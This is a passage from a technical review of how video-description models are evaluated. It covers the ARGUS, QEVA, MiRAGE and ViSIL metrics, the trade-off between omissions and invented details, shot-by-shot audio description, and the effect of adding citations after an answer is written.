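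An LVSum example contains both kinds of error. Qwen3-VL-235B summarised a cartoon episode in which a woman named Muriel gets trapped inside a record. People placed this at about 3:02, and the model placed it at 5:54. The model also wrote that Courage, the dog of the title, complains about spring cleaning and discovers the record, but he does neither in the video. Poor information about time could explain the late entry, but not why the model gave other characters' actions to the main character. Running the same model with reliable times attached to every frame would help to separate the causes. If slot-filling produced the wrong times, they should improve, while a narrative prior could leave the invented actions in place.

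## ARGUS, QEVA and MiRAGE: measuring what a description invents and what it leaves out

A timeline can get every time right and still leave out most of the video, and MuRGAt would not detect the omissions. To measure them, a test needs a record of what happened. NOAH used written lists of events. ARGUS uses a detailed human caption, QEVA uses quiz questions that a model writes after watching the video, and MiRAGE uses a reference article based on several videos.

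### Two kinds of coverage

Suppose a video contains ten events. A terse description reports four of them in four correct sentences, each with a citation. A flowing description has ten sentences, of which eight report real events and two report events that never happen. Seven of the true sentences have correct citations. The remaining true sentence and the two invented ones have none.

| | Terse | Flowing |
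|---|---|---|
| Precision | 4/4 = 100% | 8/10 = 80% |
| Content coverage | 4/10 = 40% | 8/10 = 80% |
| F1 of the two rows above | 57% | 80% |
| Citation coverage | 4/4 = 100% | 7/10 = 70% |

Content coverage is recall measured against the video, and the flowing description scores higher on it. The terse description scores higher on precision and citation coverage. But citation coverage depends only on the text, so the flowing description could reach 100% by attaching arbitrary citations to its last three sentences, without becoming any more accurate.

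The flowing description gets a higher F1 score because F1 counts omissions and inventions equally. Someone using the text as evidence of what happened might reasonably prefer the terse one.

### ARGUS: checking sentences against a human caption

Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues, in *ARGUS*, a benchmark presented at the ICCV computer-vision conference in 2025, collected 500 videos averaging 26 seconds. Each has a human caption, and these average 477 words. GPT-4o compares the model's description with this caption but does not watch the video. It labels each sentence in three ways:

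- its type: a summary, a visual description or an action
- a verdict: the caption entails it, contradicts it or leaves it undetermined
- the line of the caption that supports it, if there is one

A sentence gets a penalty of 1 if the caption does not entail it, whether the caption contradicts it or merely fails to mention it. Supported summaries and visual descriptions get no penalty. Neither do supported actions in the right order, but each pair in the wrong order adds 0.1. An algorithm then finds the alignment of the two texts with the lowest total penalty, so that one bad match does not make many correct sentences look out of order.

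With n sentences in the description, of which d are supported actions, the hallucination cost is:

$$\text{Cost}_H=100\times\frac{\text{lowest total cost}}{(n-d)+0.1\cdot\frac{d(d-1)}{2}}$$

The denominator is the highest cost possible, which would occur if the supported actions came in reverse order and all the other sentences failed. The omission cost is calculated with the two texts swapped, so GPT-4o checks whether the description entails each sentence of the human caption.

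If all the sentences in the ten-event example describe actions in the right order, and the human caption has one sentence per event, the terse description has a hallucination cost of 0 and an omission cost of 6/6.6, or 91%. The flowing description scores 2/4.8, or 42%, on both. A fifth of its sentences are invented, but its hallucination cost is about twice that because supported actions add little to the denominator. If only four of its eight true sentences described actions, its hallucination cost would be 30%.

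An ARGUS cost is therefore not the percentage of a description that is false, although the paper sometimes treats it that way. The formula also penalises ordering errors only lightly. A description that contained all ten actions but swapped two neighbouring ones would have a cost of about 2%.

### What the ARGUS costs show

Rawal and colleagues gave 23 models 16 frames from each video. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest hallucination cost, 41%, and an omission cost of about 60%. Like the terse writer in the example, a version of LLaVA-NeXT-Video with extra training on preferred answers had a relatively low hallucination cost, 45%, but a high omission cost, 85%.

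Models that invented more usually omitted more too, with a correlation of 0.65 between the hallucination and omission costs. Models that wrote longer descriptions had somewhat higher hallucination costs (a correlation of 0.32), but length had almost no relationship with omission (0.09).

A separate experiment shows why a hallucination score needs an omission score beside it. *Sink-Token-Aware Pruning for Fine-Grained Video Understanding in Efficient Video LLMs* (2026) reports a model's ARGUS costs before and after 90% of its visual tokens were discarded. With one pruning method, FastVid, the hallucination cost fell from 55.1% to 51.5%, which alone would suggest that the model had improved, but the omission cost rose from 73.3% to 79.0%. Another method, VisionZip, made both costs worse.

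Larger models did not consistently invent more in these results. Gemini 2.0 Pro had a hallucination cost of 48%, seven points above Gemini 2.0 Flash. The two models are from the same generation, so this comparison is cleaner than Gemini 3 Pro against Gemini 2.5 Flash, although Google has not published their sizes. But GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini tied at about 44%. Among open-weight families of up to 8 billion parameters, larger models generally had lower costs of both kinds. The exception was InternVL2, whose costs rose from the 1B to the 4B model and fell again at 8B.

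Stronger models made fewer errors, but the improvement was smaller for visual details than for actions. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o made slightly more errors in summary sentences than some weaker models, because they wrote about motives, atmosphere and mood. This is the ARGUS result closest to Wan and colleagues' idea of a model embellishing a story. But summary sentences contributed little to the total cost, and a caption that does not mention a mood cannot show that the mood is wrong.

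The wording of the prompt made little difference to how much the models hallucinated. Four models each received three alternative prompts, including one that asked for a scene-by-scene account, and their average hallucination costs changed by at most about two points. The paper does not give separate results for the scene-by-scene prompt.

Gong and colleagues tested five open models in 2026. Their hallucination costs ranged from 51% to 66%, but their omission costs were all between 82% and 84%. A caption of nearly 500 words for a short clip probably contains so much detail that all five models miss most of it.

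### QEVA: a quiz about the video

A human caption of that length is expensive to write. Jung and Kim (2025), in *QEVA*, do without one. They start from the idea that a good summary can stand in for the video, so a reader who has only the summary should be able to answer questions about what happened. Gemini 1.5 Pro handles the video and GPT-4o handles the text:

- **Coverage:** Gemini watches the video and writes ten questions about its main ideas, causes and themes. GPT-4o answers them from the summary alone.
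- **Factuality:** GPT-4o takes ten details from the summary, such as an action, a colour and a place, and writes a question about each. Gemini answers from the video, and the summary gets credit when the answers match.
- **Chronology:** Gemini lists the main events in order and writes ten questions about that order. GPT-4o answers from the summary.

Another model filters the questions. It discards those it can answer without any context, and those it gets wrong even with the context. Each score is the share of the remaining questions answered correctly, and the final score is their mean:

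$$\text{QEVA}=\frac{\text{Coverage}+\text{Factuality}+\text{Chronology}}{3}$$

The filter could hide inventions if it checks factuality questions against the video. If a summary falsely says that a woman laughs, the factuality question "Does the woman laugh?" has "yes" as its expected answer. A filtering model given the video will answer "no", and the filter will discard the question as faulty. The method works only if the filter receives the summary for these questions. Jung and Kim say that it receives the video or the summary as appropriate, but they don't specify which it receives for factuality.

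In the ten-event example, with one coverage question per event, the terse description scores 40% for coverage and 100% for factuality, and the flowing one scores 80% for both. Chronology widens the gap because GPT-4o can compare two events only if the summary mentions both. Of the 45 possible pairs of events, the terse description includes 6 (13%) and the flowing one 28 (62%). If the questions sample these pairs evenly and GPT-4o never guesses, the final scores are 51% and 74%. An omission lowers both coverage and chronology, so QEVA favours the fuller description even more clearly than F1 does.

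QEVA may also favour summaries that tell a story. The coverage prompt asks for questions about conflicts, motives and causes, and excludes timestamps and simple factual questions. A plain list of shots could report every event correctly without explaining why anyone acted. A summary that guesses a motive gets credit if Gemini guessed the same one. The chronology score covers order but not timing, so a timeline with an invented entry every ten seconds can score 100% if its events are in sequence.

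To validate QEVA, Jung and Kim had four models summarise 200 videos averaging about 15 minutes, and 20 people rated the 800 summaries. QEVA's scores had a Kendall's τ of 0.65 with the human ratings, compared with 0.54 for a video model that rated the summaries directly. BLEU-1, which counts the words that a summary shares with a human reference, had a τ of 0.02.

Part of QEVA's success comes from separating strong models from weak ones. Within the summaries of a single model, τ was 0.43 to 0.45 for three of the models and 0.15 for Video-LLaVA. For Qwen2.5-VL's summaries, BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning to the human reference, did better than QEVA (0.52 against 0.45). The published p-values fit a sample of 80 summaries, not 800. If the correlations come from the smaller sample, each single-model figure may be based on only about 20 summaries.

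### MiRAGE: articles written from several videos

Citations matter more when a text draws on many sources. In *WikiVideo*, Martin, Kriz and colleagues (2025) had models write the opening of a Wikipedia-style article about a real event from several videos of it. To produce reference articles, they split the openings of existing Wikipedia articles into claims. Annotators marked whether each video supported each claim through its pictures, sound or on-screen text, and the researchers rewrote the openings to contain only supported claims. The collection covers 52 events and 398 videos, averaging 51 claims per event.

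In one example, Qwen2.5-VL described a single video of the 2019 Notre-Dame fire as showing a fire in a historic cathedral, probably Notre-Dame, whose spire collapses. A text model combined such descriptions into a fluent article with the date of the fire, the building's history and the French president's pledge to rebuild. The researchers marked some of the article's details as absent from the videos. The text model had added them even though its prompt withheld the name of the event and prohibited outside knowledge.

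Martin, Walden and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Through the MIRAGE*, built the MiRAGE metric for such articles. It splits the article and the reference into claims, C_P and C_R. The function s(a, b) equals 1 if b supports a, and 0 otherwise. P is the article, E is the collection of videos, and D(c) is the set of videos cited for claim c:

$$\text{InfoP}=\frac{1}{|C_P|}\sum_{c\in C_P}s(c,E),\qquad \text{InfoR}=\frac{1}{|C_R|}\sum_{c\in C_R}s(c,P)$$

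$$\text{CiteP}=\frac{1}{|C_P|}\sum_{c\in C_P}s(c,D(c)),\qquad \text{CiteR}=\frac{1}{|C_R|}\sum_{c\in C_R}\max_{v}\,s(c,S_v)$$

In the last formula, v runs over the cited videos that support claim c, and S_v is the set of sentences that cite v. InfoF1 and CiteF1 are the harmonic means of each pair. Here are the scores for the two descriptions, if each event is one claim and a claim without a citation counts as unsupported:

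| | What it measures | Terse | Flowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoP | Claims that the videos support | 100% | 80% |
| InfoR | Reference claims that the text contains | 40% | 80% |
| CiteP | Claims that their cited videos support | 100% | 70% |
| CiteR | Reference claims that the text contains with a correct citation | 40% | 70% |

InfoR measures content coverage. CiteR combines content coverage with correct citation, unlike MuRGAt's citation recall, which doesn't count omissions. Every claim in the terse description is cited, but the description still scores 40%.

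A MiRAGE citation points to a whole video, so the reader has to find the relevant moment. Unlike a MuRGAt citation, it does not test timing. *MARQUIS* (2026), a later system for writing such articles, attaches timestamps to its evidence notes when available. Its most conservative output kept the link between evidence and video but did not read as a coherent article.

The human validation covered ten events and three ways of generating an article. InfoF1 scores that people worked out by hand from the reference article agreed fairly well with other people's ratings of overall quality (τ of 0.49 to 0.81). Those ratings correlated little with whether the videos supported the claims (−0.06 to 0.23). The raters had read the reference articles but not watched the videos, so they could not have recognised many of the grounding errors.

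### ViSIL: how much information a summary loses

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ViSIL*, measure omission through a model's predictions. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a detailed caption C of the video V, and GPT-5 picks out up to 20 keywords. A third model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, tries to fill in those words, once with the video and once with only the summary S:

$$\text{ViSIL}=\log\frac{P(C\mid V)}{P(C\mid S)}$$

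If Flash gives the missing word "kettle" a probability of 0.9 with the video and 0.3 with the summary, that word adds log 3, or about 1.1, to the loss. The measure can compare summaries made of text, still pictures or both, which word-matching cannot do. In a study with 37 people, each extra unit of loss was associated with about 11% lower odds of answering a question about the video correctly.

ViSIL detects inventions poorly. Li and colleagues argue that false details act as noise and do not reduce the loss, but a false sentence that leaves the keyword probabilities unchanged does not increase it either. The flowing description could therefore score better than the terse one despite its two invented events. A model also writes the caption, so ViSIL cannot count an event as lost if the caption omits it. Scores from different evaluating models are not comparable.

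### References that leave out true details

The example assumed that the reference listed all ten events, but real references are rarely complete. Like NOAH, ARGUS counts a real event in the description as an invention if the reference omits it.

MiRAGE has a version that takes less compute because it checks claims against the reference instead of the videos. This version can mark a true claim as unsupported if the reference leaves it out. Martin, Walden and colleagues give the example "smoke billowed from the tower", a visual detail that the footage can support but a high-level article would omit. In *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), a model judge marked a wooden beam in one caption as unsupported because the reference captions did not mention a beam.

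The method of comparison can matter as much as the reference. The same study ranked 14 models by precision, once using word matching and once using Claude Haiku 4.5 to check individual claims. Qwen3.5-4B came last by word matching, with 0.313, and first by claim checking, with 0.879. Its captions were very long, and the extra words lowered its word-matching score.

Khedia, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Scores, Opposite Failures*, tested word matching on much newer models. Six models described 196 clips, most of them under 30 seconds, and trained annotators either accepted or corrected each overall description. BLEU-4, which counts shared sequences of up to four words, could not separate the accepted descriptions from the rejected ones. Its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen accepted description scores higher than a rejected one, was 0.51, where 0.5 is chance. Using only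 the annotators' corrections as references did not help.

BLEU-4 also ranked Qwen3.8-27B third of the six models, while the annotators ranked it last. Part of its advantage on BLEU-4 came from references that included descriptions by Qwen3.8-Max, the flagship of the same series. The annotators corrected 47% of the descriptions from Qwen3.8-27B and 28% of those from Qwen3.8-Max. This is further evidence against the idea that larger models generally describe video less faithfully, though the corrections covered omissions as well as inventions.

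A reference can also divide the action differently from the description. *OmniCapBench* (2026) allows for this, as when a model splits one action into three short shots and the annotator wrote a single entry. It matches the texts in both directions, so terse descriptions lose recall and speculative ones lose precision. It also checks the timing of sounds, whereas ARGUS, QEVA and MiRAGE do not check the timing of any event.

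### Judges that cannot see the error

Model judges usually agree with one another. Replacing GPT-4o in ARGUS with four other text models produced similar rankings, with correlations of 0.92 or more, and people agreed with the judge's decisions 91% of the time. In *AVSCap* (2026), three newer judges ranked three captioning models in the same order on 200 videos. But all of these judges compare one text with another, so their agreement does not rule out mistakes in the reference, as with NOAH's two judges.

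Checking claims against the video avoids that problem but is much harder for a model. Martin, Walden and colleagues tested how well 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models judge whether a source supports a claim. With a reference article as the source, the text model reached an AUC of 0.86. With the video, the vision model reached 0.53, barely better than chance, and training on 1,988 labelled claims raised it to 0.75. The main experiments used the untrained vision model to check claims against the videos. This probably explains why citation precision agreed less with human judgments of grounding when measured against the videos (τ of 0.17) than against the reference (0.45), although the videos should be the better test.

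Larger judges have trouble too. When Li and colleagues swapped the still pictures in a summary for wrong ones, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy at deciding whether the summary matched the video fell to 50%, though it handled altered text well. People had more trouble with altered text, which reduced their accuracy by 9% when the summary had one picture and by 43% when it had three, so accurate pictures seem to make readers less alert to false sentences. That test used only six videos.

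Khedia and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro list the defects in descriptions from five of their six models. Its defect counts separated accepted from rejected descriptions with an AUC of 0.56. The comparison put Gemini at some disadvantage, because it counted defects in a detailed timeline as well as in the overall description that the annotators were judging. The study also did not measure how often two annotators would agree. Even so, the result gives little reason to trust an automatic count of errors in a single description.

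A judge model that has the same biases as the model that wrote the description may also accept its invented details, as MuRGAt's Gemini judges might with text from Gemini models. ARGUS reduces this risk by using human captions. The risk is greater in QEVA because a model writes both the questions and the expected answers. Jung and Kim acknowledge that some questions may be about things that never happened, and they warn that the judge may prefer text written by models.

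Even an accurate score may not show where an error began. Gong and colleagues tested whether five existing benchmark scores predicted how much a video system's answers improved when it was given the right stretch of footage. They found no detectable relationship for any of the five, but with nine system configurations they could have detected only a strong one.

Judges find more errors when they read less text at a time. Khedia and colleagues had the same annotators check each model's overall description and then its timeline, one time window at a time. They recorded camera errors, such as describing a camera movement as a movement of the subject, in 2.7% of the overall descriptions and 12.8% of the timelines. They also recorded every other kind of error 1.5 to 2.8 times as often in the timelines. Part of the increase comes from closer reading and part from the format, because the timeline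 had a separate field for camera behaviour, which required models to make claims they could leave out of the overall description.

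## Shot-by-shot description: what it gains and what it loses

Describing one shot at a time leaves less room for invented links between shots, as Wan and colleagues argued about Gemini 2.5 Flash. But many links are real, and without them a reader may not understand the video.

### One scene, written twice

Suppose the kitchen clip contains these four shots around the falling cup. A plain list would read:

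1. **1:05–1:11.** A woman in a green apron stirs a pot on a stove. A cat sits on a table beside a red cup. A wall clock shows 4:10.
2. **1:11–1:14.** A red cup falls off the edge of a table.
3. **1:14–1:18.** A cat runs along a hallway. The stove is visible through a doorway behind it.
4. **1:18–1:25.** A woman in a green apron, seen from behind, sweeps up red pieces. A wall clock shows 4:25.

A story version might read: "While a woman cooks, her cat knocks a red cup off the table and runs into the hallway outside the kitchen. A moment later, the woman sweeps up the pieces."

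| Link the story adds | Type | Does the footage support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The cat knocks the cup off | Cause | No. No shot shows the cat touching the cup |
| The same woman cooks and sweeps | Identity | Probably. The apron matches, but shot 4 does not show her face |
| The sweeping comes "a moment later" | Elapsed time | No. The clocks are 15 minutes apart |
| The hallway is outside the kitchen | Place | Yes. The doorway shows the stove |
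| The cat belongs to the woman | Relationship | No |

The list contains none of these five claims. It also doesn't state that the same woman appears twice or that the hallway adjoins the kitchen. The reader has to infer these facts, and leaving them out lowers content coverage if the reference includes them.

Support for a link often comes from two shots together. In MuRGAt, for example, the claim about the hallway could pass with citations to shots 1 and 3. No combination of shots would support the claim that the cat knocked the cup over, but an editor who cuts from a cat beside a cup to the cup falling probably wants viewers to infer this. In a drama, a description that omits the cause may omit the point of the scene.

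### Shot2Story: captions first, links afterwards

*Shot2Story* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is a dataset of 42,958 short web videos in which people checked the descriptions of the shots separately from the links between them. Software split each video at its cuts. The average video lasts 17 seconds and has 4.4 shots. MiniGPT-4, an early model for describing images, drafted a caption for each shot from four frames. Annotators corrected the drafts and deleted guesses about emotion and atmosphere, changing more than 80% of these visual captions. They also wrote separate captions for the speech.

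GPT-4 then combined the corrected captions and the transcript into a summary of each video without seeing the footage. Annotators checked the summaries against the footage and corrected more than 40% of them. This lower figure does not show that joining shots is easier than describing them, because GPT-4 was the stronger model and started from text that people had already checked.

The preprint of *Shot2Story* (2023) includes the prompt for joining shot captions into a summary with GPT-4. The prompt includes an instruction not to make up a plot, but also a statement that the shots are supposed to be coherent. Even so, about 30% of the summaries failed to connect objects or scenes across shots. In one, GPT-4 lost track of a black car after a cut. A language model that joins captions can therefore miss real links between shots as well as invent false ones.

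One published summary includes two inferences that passed the human check. The video advertises ready-scooped avocado. A man hurts himself while chopping, somebody scoops out an avocado, a woman with her arm in a cast gives a thumbs-up, and a bowl of guacamole appears beside a plastic container. The summary suggests that the woman hurt herself preparing food and that she approves of the product. No shot shows either, though the advertiser probably meant both. The summary marks them as guesses with "might" and "possibly", so readers can separate them from what the shots show. A fact checker that removed those words would turn reasonable guesses into unsupported claims.

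Han and colleagues also tested whether knowing the shot boundaries helps a model write summaries. One model received 16 frames spread evenly over the video. Another received four frames per shot, grouped by shot, which came to about 18 for an average video. The BLEU-4 score, which measures word overlap, rose from 7.8 to 12.4. A version with shot boundaries but no transcript still reached 10.4. In one example, the model without shot boundaries put two scenes in the wrong order.

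The number of frames barely changed on average, so the shot boundaries probably helped. However, the reference summaries also came from shot captions, so part of the gain may reflect a similar format. Even with shot boundaries, the best model hallucinated a logo in the final shot of one video.

A language model that read only the summaries generated by the best system answered 40.5% of the dataset's questions correctly, while four video models scored 10 to 15%. The comparison favours the summaries because Han and colleagues had discarded every question that more than two of those four models answered correctly, and because the summarising system had a transcript that the video models lacked.

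### Shot-by-Shot: using the neighbouring shots

Audio description is a spoken account of what is on screen, usually placed between lines of dialogue, for people who are blind or have low vision. *Shot-by-Shot* (Xie, Han and colleagues, ICCV 2025) presents a system that writes these accounts for films and television. The system also uses footage from outside the shot it is describing.

The method starts with the interval that needs a description and finds the shots that overlap it. It then adds as many as two shots before and two after, which average less than four seconds each. The model receives 16 frames from the interval and 16 from the surrounding footage. Each frame has its shot number in the corner, so the prompt can specify which shots to describe, such as 2 and 3, while the other shots serve as context.

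The software also gives the model two kinds of information about editing. One is the thread, a group of shots from the same camera position. In a conversation filmed from two sides, shots 0 and 2 might show one speaker and shots 1 and 3 the other. To find threads, the software compares the last frame of an earlier shot with the first frame of a later one, and groups the shots if matching details appear in roughly the same positions. The prompt lists which shots share a camera position and includes an instruction to explain why.

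Shot scale measures how close the camera appears to be, from 0 for an extreme close-up to 4 for a long shot. The system averages the scales of the shots it has to describe. It adds a request for facial expressions if the average is 1.5 or less, for key objects if it is 2 to 3, and for the surroundings if it is 3.5 or more.

A video language model (Qwen2-VL-7B in the main set-up) then writes a detailed description, and a text model (LLaMA3-8B) condenses it into a short narration. The table compares the results with those of AutoAD-Zero, an earlier two-stage system, run with the same two models. Film scores come before the slash and television scores after it.

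| Measure | What it compares with the human description | AutoAD-Zero | Shot-by-Shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | Wording, with more weight on rarer phrases | 21.9 / 26.4 | 26.3 / 31.1 |
| CRITIC | Names of characters | 44.3 / 41.6 | 47.8 / 42.2 |
| Action score | Actions, ignoring who performs them | 26.9 / 22.1 | 28.4 / 23.9 |

Most of these gains exceed the variation between repeated runs, which had a standard deviation of at most 0.5 points on any measure. Neighbouring shots contributed much of the improvement. In a separate comparison, adding them raised CIDEr from 22.4 to 25.1 for films and from 26.0 to 28.9 for television, and one shot on each side gave nearly the full benefit. Two human descriptions of the same film moment had an action score of about 46 to 48 when compared with each other, well above the system's score.

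In two examples, describing each shot strictly on its own would have made the description less accurate or less complete. In a scene from *The Big Bang Theory*, the banknotes in Penny's hands are hard to see during the interval but clear in the next shot. AutoAD-Zero wrote that she was examining a ring, while Shot-by-Shot wrote that she takes the money. In *The Asphalt Jungle*, shots of a man alternate with shots of a woman on a couch. AutoAD-Zero described only the woman, but Shot-by-Shot linked the alternating shots and wrote that the man looks at her. The human description also has him watching her.

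None of the three measures is designed to count invented events, and the action score ignores extra actions by design. The results therefore show that the system captures more of what human describers mention, but not that it invents less. The supplement to *Shot-by-Shot* includes a case where the system turned a gift into candy and had someone eat it. Using GPT-4o as the base model reduced the error. In another case, the system had only two shots on either side for context, not the whole story, and it described a sleeping woman but missed the return of an insect that mattered to the plot.

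### Errors within a single short step

Describing shots separately does not help if the individual descriptions are wrong. In *The Path to Large Scale Dense Video Captioning*, Choghari, Sansone and colleagues (2026) measured such errors at Scale Labs, the research arm of a company that labels training data, using about 2,300 short steps from recordings of robots and people handling objects. Human annotators had already marked the start and end of each step.

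A model judge compared each caption with a human label and accepted it only if it named the right action, object and destination or source. "Stack the green packet on the table" would fail if the packet went on top of another packet. The best set-up, which used Gemini 3.1 Pro, produced acceptable captions for 63.7% of the steps.

The published error breakdown comes from a cheaper set-up using Gemini 3.1 Flash, which failed on 890 steps. In 82% of these failures, the caption named a wrong object, destination or source, and in 37% the action itself was right. Confusing two similar packets is a perceptual error that can be explained without a storyline. Some steps failed in every experiment, in some cases because still frames could not show whether a hand was putting something into a bag or taking it out.

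Changing from Flash to a Pro model raised the score from 61.0% to 63.0% with the same kind of input. If Pro is the larger model, this is weak evidence against the idea that larger models describe short clips less faithfully. Each result comes from a single run, and Choghari and colleagues warn against reading much into differences below one or two points.

The experiments with context are more informative about the narrative prior. Flash scored 49.2% without added context and 61.0% with its best input format, which added frames from the previous and next steps and close-ups of the hands. Adding Flash's own captions of the earlier steps to that format lowered the score to 57.8%.

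At the first step in each series, where there was no earlier caption, 45 captions improved and 44 got worse. At the second step, 57 improved and 101 got worse. Two thirds of the captions that got worse at the second step followed a correct earlier caption, so repeating an earlier mistake does not explain most of them. In one case, the earlier caption correctly described somebody screwing in a light bulb. The next clip showed a new bulb going into the socket, but the model wrote "Turn on the lightbulb."

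The added text evidently led the model to predict the next step in a familiar task instead of describing the frames. This is more direct evidence than the NOAH experiment provides, because only the text changed, not the footage. However, it concerns the expected order of steps in a task, which is narrower than a general preference for coherent stories. The contrast with Shot-by-Shot also suggests that the form of the context matters, because extra frames give a model more evidence about the current shot, while its own earlier sentences mainly give it text to continue.

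### What audio describers aim for

Professional guidance on audio description generally favours plain wording. The first rule in the Described and Captioned Media Program's *Audio Description Tip Sheet* is "Describe what you see." BATI-ITAO's *Description of visual information*, part of a Canadian course on web accessibility, tells describers not to interpret, censor or comment. The University of Hawaii's *AD Conventions (Principles)* cites a 2010 comparison of guidelines from six countries, most of which agreed on describing who, what, when and where in objective language. Practice may differ, as A11y Canada's *Audio Description Guidelines* call describing what one observes the most basic requirement but say that describers routinely ignore it.

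An example from the Perkins School for the Blind, reproduced in DubBot's *The Importance of Audio Description*, shows how a describer can separate observation from inference. One version describes a man named Andy standing in the rain with open arms, "embracing his new freedom". The plain version describes his outstretched arms, tilted head and closed eyes. A listener who knows that Andy has just escaped can infer what the gesture means, but one who missed the escape may learn only that a man is standing in the rain.

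A describer can use plain wording and still take the plot into account. Netflix's *Audio Description Style Guide v2.5* sets the goal of conveying information that is critical to the plot or integral to a character, which is a rule about which details to include. A describer can mention the cat beside the cup because it matters to the story, and still report only that the cat sits there.

Hahm, Dinh and Jin (2026) argue in *StoryTeller* that systems that treat each moment separately leave out who the characters are, why events matter and how a scene connects to earlier ones. Their system therefore keeps a record of recurring faces and a record of story facts throughout a film. It may draw suggested names or events from a public plot summary, but it records a suggestion only if a video language model classifies it as supported by the current clip. The system increases the weight of facts that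 remain relevant and gradually reduces the weight of others.

The check reduces the risk of copying a plot summary into the description, but it depends on how accurate the checking model is. It also works better for some links than for others, because a single clip can show that a woman is sweeping up red pieces but not that an event several scenes earlier caused the breakage.

Hahm and colleagues report better coherence, factual grounding and story comprehension than earlier systems, including in human evaluations. They also had a language model answer questions about the story using only the generated descriptions. The results support keeping a checked record of the story, but they do not show whether audiences prefer narrative to plain wording, because the systems compared also differ in the facts available to them. A study could settle this by giving blind and low-vision listeners two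 descriptions with the same facts, one plain and one narrative, and testing comprehension and enjoyment.

Another approach, used to train the describer in *READ More than What You See* (2026), is to reward coherence only after checking accuracy. A description can earn the coherence reward only if its wording overlaps enough with the human description of the same clip. A language model then estimates how naturally the description follows from the surrounding ones, ignoring copied phrases. But a description with one invented detail could still pass the overlap check.

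### How fluency is rated

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LiveStar*, offer a detailed way to rate fluency. LiveStar narrates a video as it plays. GPT-4o reads the whole narration beside a human reference and scores it from 0 to 10 on five criteria:

- **Writing logicality:** do the sentences have clear causal, temporal or inferential relationships?
- **Language fluency:** do the sentences follow one another naturally?
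- **Writing conciseness:** does the text avoid repetition and filler?
- **Semantic consistency:** do terms, pronouns and tenses stay consistent?
- **Narrative completeness:** does the text include all the key information?

GPT-4o does not receive the video, and only the last criterion directly concerns what happened in it. Text with "weak connections requiring reader inference" scores 4 to 6 for logicality, and the plain list of kitchen shots fits that description. Choppy transitions also score 4 to 6 for language fluency. If the list scored 5 on these two criteria and 10 on the others, its average would be 8. The story about the cat could score 10 on every criterion if the reference told the same story, even though the cause it gives is unsupported. A description can therefore score higher by including links that would fail a grounding test.

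Fluency and correctness rose together. Human narrations scored 7.17 for fluency and 6.73 for correctness, GPT-4o scored 5.45 and 5.03, and LiveStar scored 4.55 and 4.62. Across the 11 models with both scores, the correlation is about 0.95. This does not rule out the idea that models trade accuracy for fluency, because the two scores are not independent. The same judge produced both from human references, and the correctness score includes language quality and completeness. The references were also written as continuous stories, with words such as "then" and "finally", which puts a plain list at a disadvantage.

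### Recording the links separately

Even in a careful description, shots are sometimes the wrong unit. In an example from *Structured Stateful Relational Scripts with a High-Quality Dataset* (2026), a person keeps talking as cuts take them in or out of view. A list organised strictly by shot would have to split the utterance or repeat it. The paper's proposed script records people and events separately from shots, so one event can span several cuts.

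*Aura* (2026), a system for generating video, uses a similar script. Each person or object has a fixed label, such as PERSON_1, that any shot can refer to, and shared timestamps align the pictures with speech and other sounds. In the kitchen scene, giving the woman in shot 1 and the woman in shot 4 the same label would make explicit the claim that they are the same person, and a checker could test that claim separately from the prose.

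*PIGEONS* (2026) keeps the flowing text but carries character identities and a running summary from one clip to the next. Its prompt includes instructions to write smooth transitions and to cover brief actions, background activity and cutaways as well as the main storyline. The second instruction addresses omission, but the running summary could lead a model to predict the next event, as the earlier captions did at Scale Labs. Aura's labels and timestamps avoid some of that risk for identity and time. Aura has no separate field for causes, though, so the claim that the cat knocked over the cup would still have to go in a shot's free text.

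## Attempts to improve grounding: later citations, search programs and altered decoding

Labels and timestamps make a description easier to check, but someone still has to compare its claims with the footage. In post-hoc attribution, the model does this after it has finished writing. Wan and colleagues had models answer MuRGAt's questions without citations, then gave each model the video again along with its own answer. They asked it to add missing citations, check that each cited moment supported its claim, and correct the format. The instructions prohibited rewriting the reasoning or changing the answer, so accuracy stayed the same.

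### Citing after the answer

The table compares citations written as part of the answer (before the arrow) with citations added afterwards (after it), in percent.

| Model and questions | Coverage | F1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, WorldSense | 78.3 → 97.0 | 64.9 → 67.1 | 51.7 → 65.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, WorldSense | 95.9 → 95.1 | 66.5 → 71.4 | 64.4 → 69.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, WorldSense | 81.2 → 97.4 | 65.4 → 62.3 | 54.1 → 60.8 |
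| Gemini 3 Pro, Video-MMMU | 63.4 → 68.0 | 67.3 → 43.7 | 41.8 → 36.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Video-MMMU | 88.2 → 87.9 | 64.5 → 47.2 | 56.9 → 44.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Video-MMMU | 63.0 → 73.8 | 63.4 → 44.9 | 41.5 → 38.0 |

The method worked well on a gardening video from WorldSense. The original answer described a woman in blue overalls preparing soil in a wooden planter, but had no citation for the overalls. The second pass added citations to 0:03 for her clothes and 0:08 for the planter. These let a reader check more of the description, but did not make it more accurate.

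Most of Gemini 3 Pro's gain on WorldSense is of this kind, since the change in coverage alone would have raised its score to about 63. Gemini 3 Flash gives better evidence that a second look finds better citations, because its F1 rose by five points while its coverage barely changed. However, the two methods start from different answers, one written with citations and one without. The judge checked only 2,303 fact–citation pairs in Flash's later version, compared with 5,823 in the other, so the facts may also have been fewer or easier.

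On Video-MMMU, the second pass made all three Gemini models' citations much worse. In one example, the original answer described a circuit reaching steady state with a current of 2 amperes and cited the oscilloscope at 3:45. The second pass kept that citation but added 0:10 after "the circuit", 1:05 after "steady state" and 1:20 after "the current". Wan and colleagues call the result "citation salad", because it ties technical steps to generic introductory frames.

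Gemini 3 Pro's totals fit this example. The judge checked 4,079 fact–citation pairs after the second pass, up from 1,763, although coverage rose by less than five points. Recall also fell, from 71.3% to 47.2%, so many facts had no adequate citation. Surplus citations alone would have lowered only precision.

Wan and colleagues attribute the split to the type of question. A model answers many Video-MMMU questions by deduction from what it knows about physics or accounting, and the second pass then has to find visual evidence for those deductions. That can't be the whole explanation, because all four Qwen models improved on the same questions, with Qwen3-VL-Instruct rising from 17.5 to 42.3. These models cited badly while answering, so they may have benefited from doing one task at a time.

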